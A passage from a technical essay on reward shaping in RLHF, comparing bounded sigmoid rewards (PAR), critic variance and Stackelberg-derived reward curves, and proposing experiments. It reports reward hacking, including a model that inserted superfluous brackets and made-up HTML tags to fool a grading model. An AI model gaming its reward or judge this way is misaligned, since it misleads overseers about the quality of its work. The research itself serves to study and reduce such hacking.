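The boundary at 0.8 also probably isn't a fixed property of the reward model. Very high predictions mostly occur late in training, after the language model has had thousands of attempts at finding text that the reward model overrates. An equally high-scoring response from the starting model might well be as good as its score suggests. Calibration doesn't fully predict which methods succeed, either. The three methods that change the reward model itself were all poorly calibrated, but one of them, WARM, still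 finished with a win rate of 61%.

### What large rewards do to the critic

The critic predicts the return, G, the discounted sum of all future rewards. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make returns more variable and so harder to predict. The critic's errors then carry over into the advantages, causing large updates to the language model in the wrong direction.

The PAR paper's version of PPO could make the critic less accurate when rewards span a wider range, because it discourages the critic from moving any prediction by more than a set distance on one batch. If that distance is 0.2, a prediction can cross a fifth of PAR's range in one batch. A critic that has to follow raw scores from 0 to 6 needs at least 30 batches to cover that range, and its predictions lag behind in the meantime. However, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, which favors raw scores because its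 first predictions are already on their scale. With PAR, it has to learn a new scale.

As evidence, Fu and colleagues show that the critic's loss during PPO training is smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw scores. But the loss is a squared error, so it depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing every reward by four would divide the loss by 16, even if the critic's predictions were no better relative to the returns. A fairer measure would divide the loss by the variance of the returns, which gives the share of the variation that the critic fails to predict. PPO's normalisation also cancels the overall size of the advantages, so the critic's error matters for the language model relative to the differences between responses, and saturation shrinks those differences too.

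The plots can't show the direction of cause and effect either. A model that has started to write nonsense may get erratic scores, which would raise the critic's loss even if the critic didn't contribute to the failure.

Fu and colleagues' A2C runs on Anthropic's conversations give a better reason to consider the critic's role. Gemma2-2B, trained on raw scores, failed in two stages. Between about 15,000 and 17,000 steps, the average score rose from 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is ordinary reward hacking. Over the next 4,000 steps, the score dropped to about 1.7, and the win rate eventually fell to 40%. With PAR, the win rate stayed near 74%. Llama3.1-8B failed in the same two stages under PPO.

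Reward hacking explains only the first stage. A model that has learned to exploit the reward model should keep its high score, so a falling score suggests that the optimisation itself has broken down. A failing critic could cause this by producing bad advantages. A2C would be especially vulnerable because it lacks PPO's limits on the critic and the language model. The breakdown isn't inevitable, though, since Llama3.1-8B trained stably on raw scores with A2C.

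The first stage can occur without a critic, since Llama3.1-8B hacked its reward under GRPO, which has none. Ackermann and colleagues found a more extreme case with another critic-free method, where the reward for answers to school maths problems was a mark out of five from another language model. Without regularisation, training reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 37.5% to 1.9%. In similar runs, a smaller model added superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge. The reward in these experiments was also bounded, so a small range and the absence of a critic aren't enough to prevent hacking.

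Fu and colleagues' shifted sigmoid supports the same conclusion, because the model still hacked it even though it has exactly the same range as PAR. The uncentred sigmoid also has that range, and it did much worse than PAR. A small range therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the position of the curve matters too. Centring alone, which removes the critic's need to learn differences in level between prompts, didn't improve Wang and colleagues' results either.

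A steadier critic may therefore help to prevent the final collapse, while the decline in quality that comes before it needs a different explanation.

### Two theorems about variance

Fu and colleagues support the critic explanation with a theorem. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1, then

Var[G] ≤ 1/(1 − γ)².

The proof adds up the largest possible rewards to show that the return's absolute value is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The variance of a quantity confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the square of the interval's length.

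The theorem is correct, but its limit on variance is far too loose to explain the gain. With the paper's γ of 0.999, the limit is one million. Raw scores with a standard deviation of 3 have a variance of 9, which is well below the limit without any transform. The limit is so high because the theorem allows a full-sized reward at every token, whereas in RLHF the reward model's score arrives only at the last one. Ignoring the small KL terms, a single final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, whatever γ is.

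This simpler limit supports the idea that PAR gives the critic a less variable target. But it holds for any reward between 0 and 1, including min-max and shifted-sigmoid rewards, so it is not evidence for any particular curve.

The January 2026 version had a second theorem that seemed to favour the sigmoid specifically. A judge could compare each response with the reference response and return 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with the probability of a win being σ(z). An engineer could train on these verdicts directly. The theorem shows that, of all rewards whose average for a given response is σ(z), σ(z) itself gives the policy gradient with the lowest variance.

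The theorem shows that training on the probability σ(z) is less noisy than training on the judge's 0-or-1 verdict. This follows entirely from the condition on the average, because any reward that satisfies it must be σ(z) plus random noise with an average of zero, and adding such noise can only raise the variance. When a response ties with the reference, for example, the verdict is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the sigmoid reward is always 0.5.

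The theorem doesn't compare the sigmoid with tanh(z), log σ(z) or the raw score, because it covers only rewards whose average is σ(z). The same proof would show that tanh(z) has the lowest variance among all rewards whose average is tanh(z). Low variance also isn't a sufficient goal, since a constant reward has zero variance and the model learns nothing from it. The latest version of the paper omits this theorem.

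### The case for making rewards larger

So far, shrinking the reward has looked like a benefit or at worst a side effect. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, argue that it can be harmful, because a strong KL penalty preserves the starting model's faults along with its strengths. (They are a different team from the one that proposed the log-sigmoid.)

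In their example, the starting model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral answer at 2 and the other at 1. With β = 1, training on these values raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%. Training on rewards of 3 and 0 instead raises it to 69%, which gives the user an average value of 1.69 rather than 1.23. A sigmoid centred halfway between the two original values would shrink the gap between the rewards from 1 to about 0.24, so the share of neutral answers would rise only to 12%.

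With just two answers, tripling the gap is the same as dividing β by three. To find the form of the best reward in general, Wang, Lin and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then makes the best reply. The engineer moves first by choosing any reward between 0 and a limit B, and the language model is then trained to the optimum of the usual KL-regularised objective. The engineer's aim is to maximise the average value of the resulting answers to the user.

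The best choice is a step function, with a reward of B for every response above some threshold and 0 for every response below it. Making a response more likely raises the average value only if that response is worth more than the current average, so the engineer should give the full reward to everything above the average and nothing to the rest. The threshold therefore has to equal the average value that the trained model achieves. In the political example, with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69.

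A step function is awkward to use, because a tiny change in score can switch the reward on or off. Wang, Lin and colleagues soften it to

u = B · σ(α(r − m)),

where m is the threshold and α here sets the steepness. This is a centred sigmoid. Setting both B and α to 1 and replacing m with a reference score gives PAR with one reference response. An argument for amplifying rewards thus arrives at nearly the same curve as an argument for restraining them, but for a different reason. In the game, the curve flattens at the top because good responses are already getting the maximum reward, whether or not the reward model is reliable there.

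The game also suggests where to centre the curve. If scores under the starting model are Gaussian and B/β = 3, solving the game's equation gives a threshold about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, near the 88th percentile. This is close to the reference that the log-sigmoid uses for helpfulness and well above PAR's typical reference.

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the method by steering Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct during text generation, without reinforcement learning. They tuned the strength of the unshaped reward and used the same strength for every method. With ARGS, which adjusts next-token probabilities according to the reward model, their curve raised the average reward model score by 0.10 to 0.32 points in four settings. In one of these, the average score was 3.26 with the unshaped reward, 3.29 with a simple cap, 3.30 with a curve centred on the average score, and 3.40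 with the curve with the higher threshold.

These scores come from the same reward model that guided the writing, so they can't rule out reward hacking. GPT-4 rated responses from the new method as better than or equal to those from the unshaped one 67% of the time, but two equally good methods would get the same figure if a third of the comparisons were ties.

The theory also assumes that the engineer knows what each response is worth to the user. If the reward model overrates the aerospace nonsense, a step function gives it the full reward, and the only protection is the limit B on how far the model can move. Whether an engineer should amplify or shrink rewards depends on whether the starting model or the reward model is less trustworthy on a given prompt. Fu and colleagues' experiments, with a weak penalty and a small reward model, mostly show what happens when the reward model is the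 less trustworthy of the two.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Ackermann and colleagues have already used a suitable setup to study a method from Liu and colleagues that periodically resets the KL penalty to measure drift from the current model instead of the starting model. They relabelled a set of summaries with a large "gold" reward model and used smaller models for training. The gold model stands in for true quality, so they could score each trained model exactly and plot the result against its KL divergence. They tried a range of β values for the ordinary penalty, and none matched the resets, even though in theory several resets give the same optimum as a smaller β without resets.

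The same approach would work for PAR. The first step is to train two PPO runs, one on the centred score z with β = 0.02 and the other on z/4 with β = 0.005. These runs have the same optimum and, once PPO has normalised the advantages, should receive the same updates if their critics predict equally well. They differ only in the size of the numbers the critic has to fit. If z/4 does better, large rewards are harming the critic.

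The second step is to train on z, σ(z) and tanh(z), each with perhaps six values of the KL weight β, and plot the gold score against KL divergence. If the points for all three rewards fall on one line, the sigmoid does nothing that raising β wouldn't do. If σ(z) and tanh(z) give higher gold scores than z at the same KL divergence, flattening the reward has a benefit that raising β doesn't.

The third step is to repeat the sweep with Dr. GRPO, which has no critic and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO would be a poor choice because dividing by the standard deviation would undo much of the transform. If σ(z) still does better with Dr. GRPO, a steadier critic can't be the reason.

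With three random seeds per setting, the two sweeps would take 108 runs and the paired test another six. That is about four times as many models as Wang and colleagues trained for their main comparison, but one epoch on a two-billion-parameter model is far shorter than any of their runs. A smaller version could drop tanh(z) and use only three KL weights, which would cut the sweeps to 36 runs and still show whether PAR beats a well-tuned penalty.
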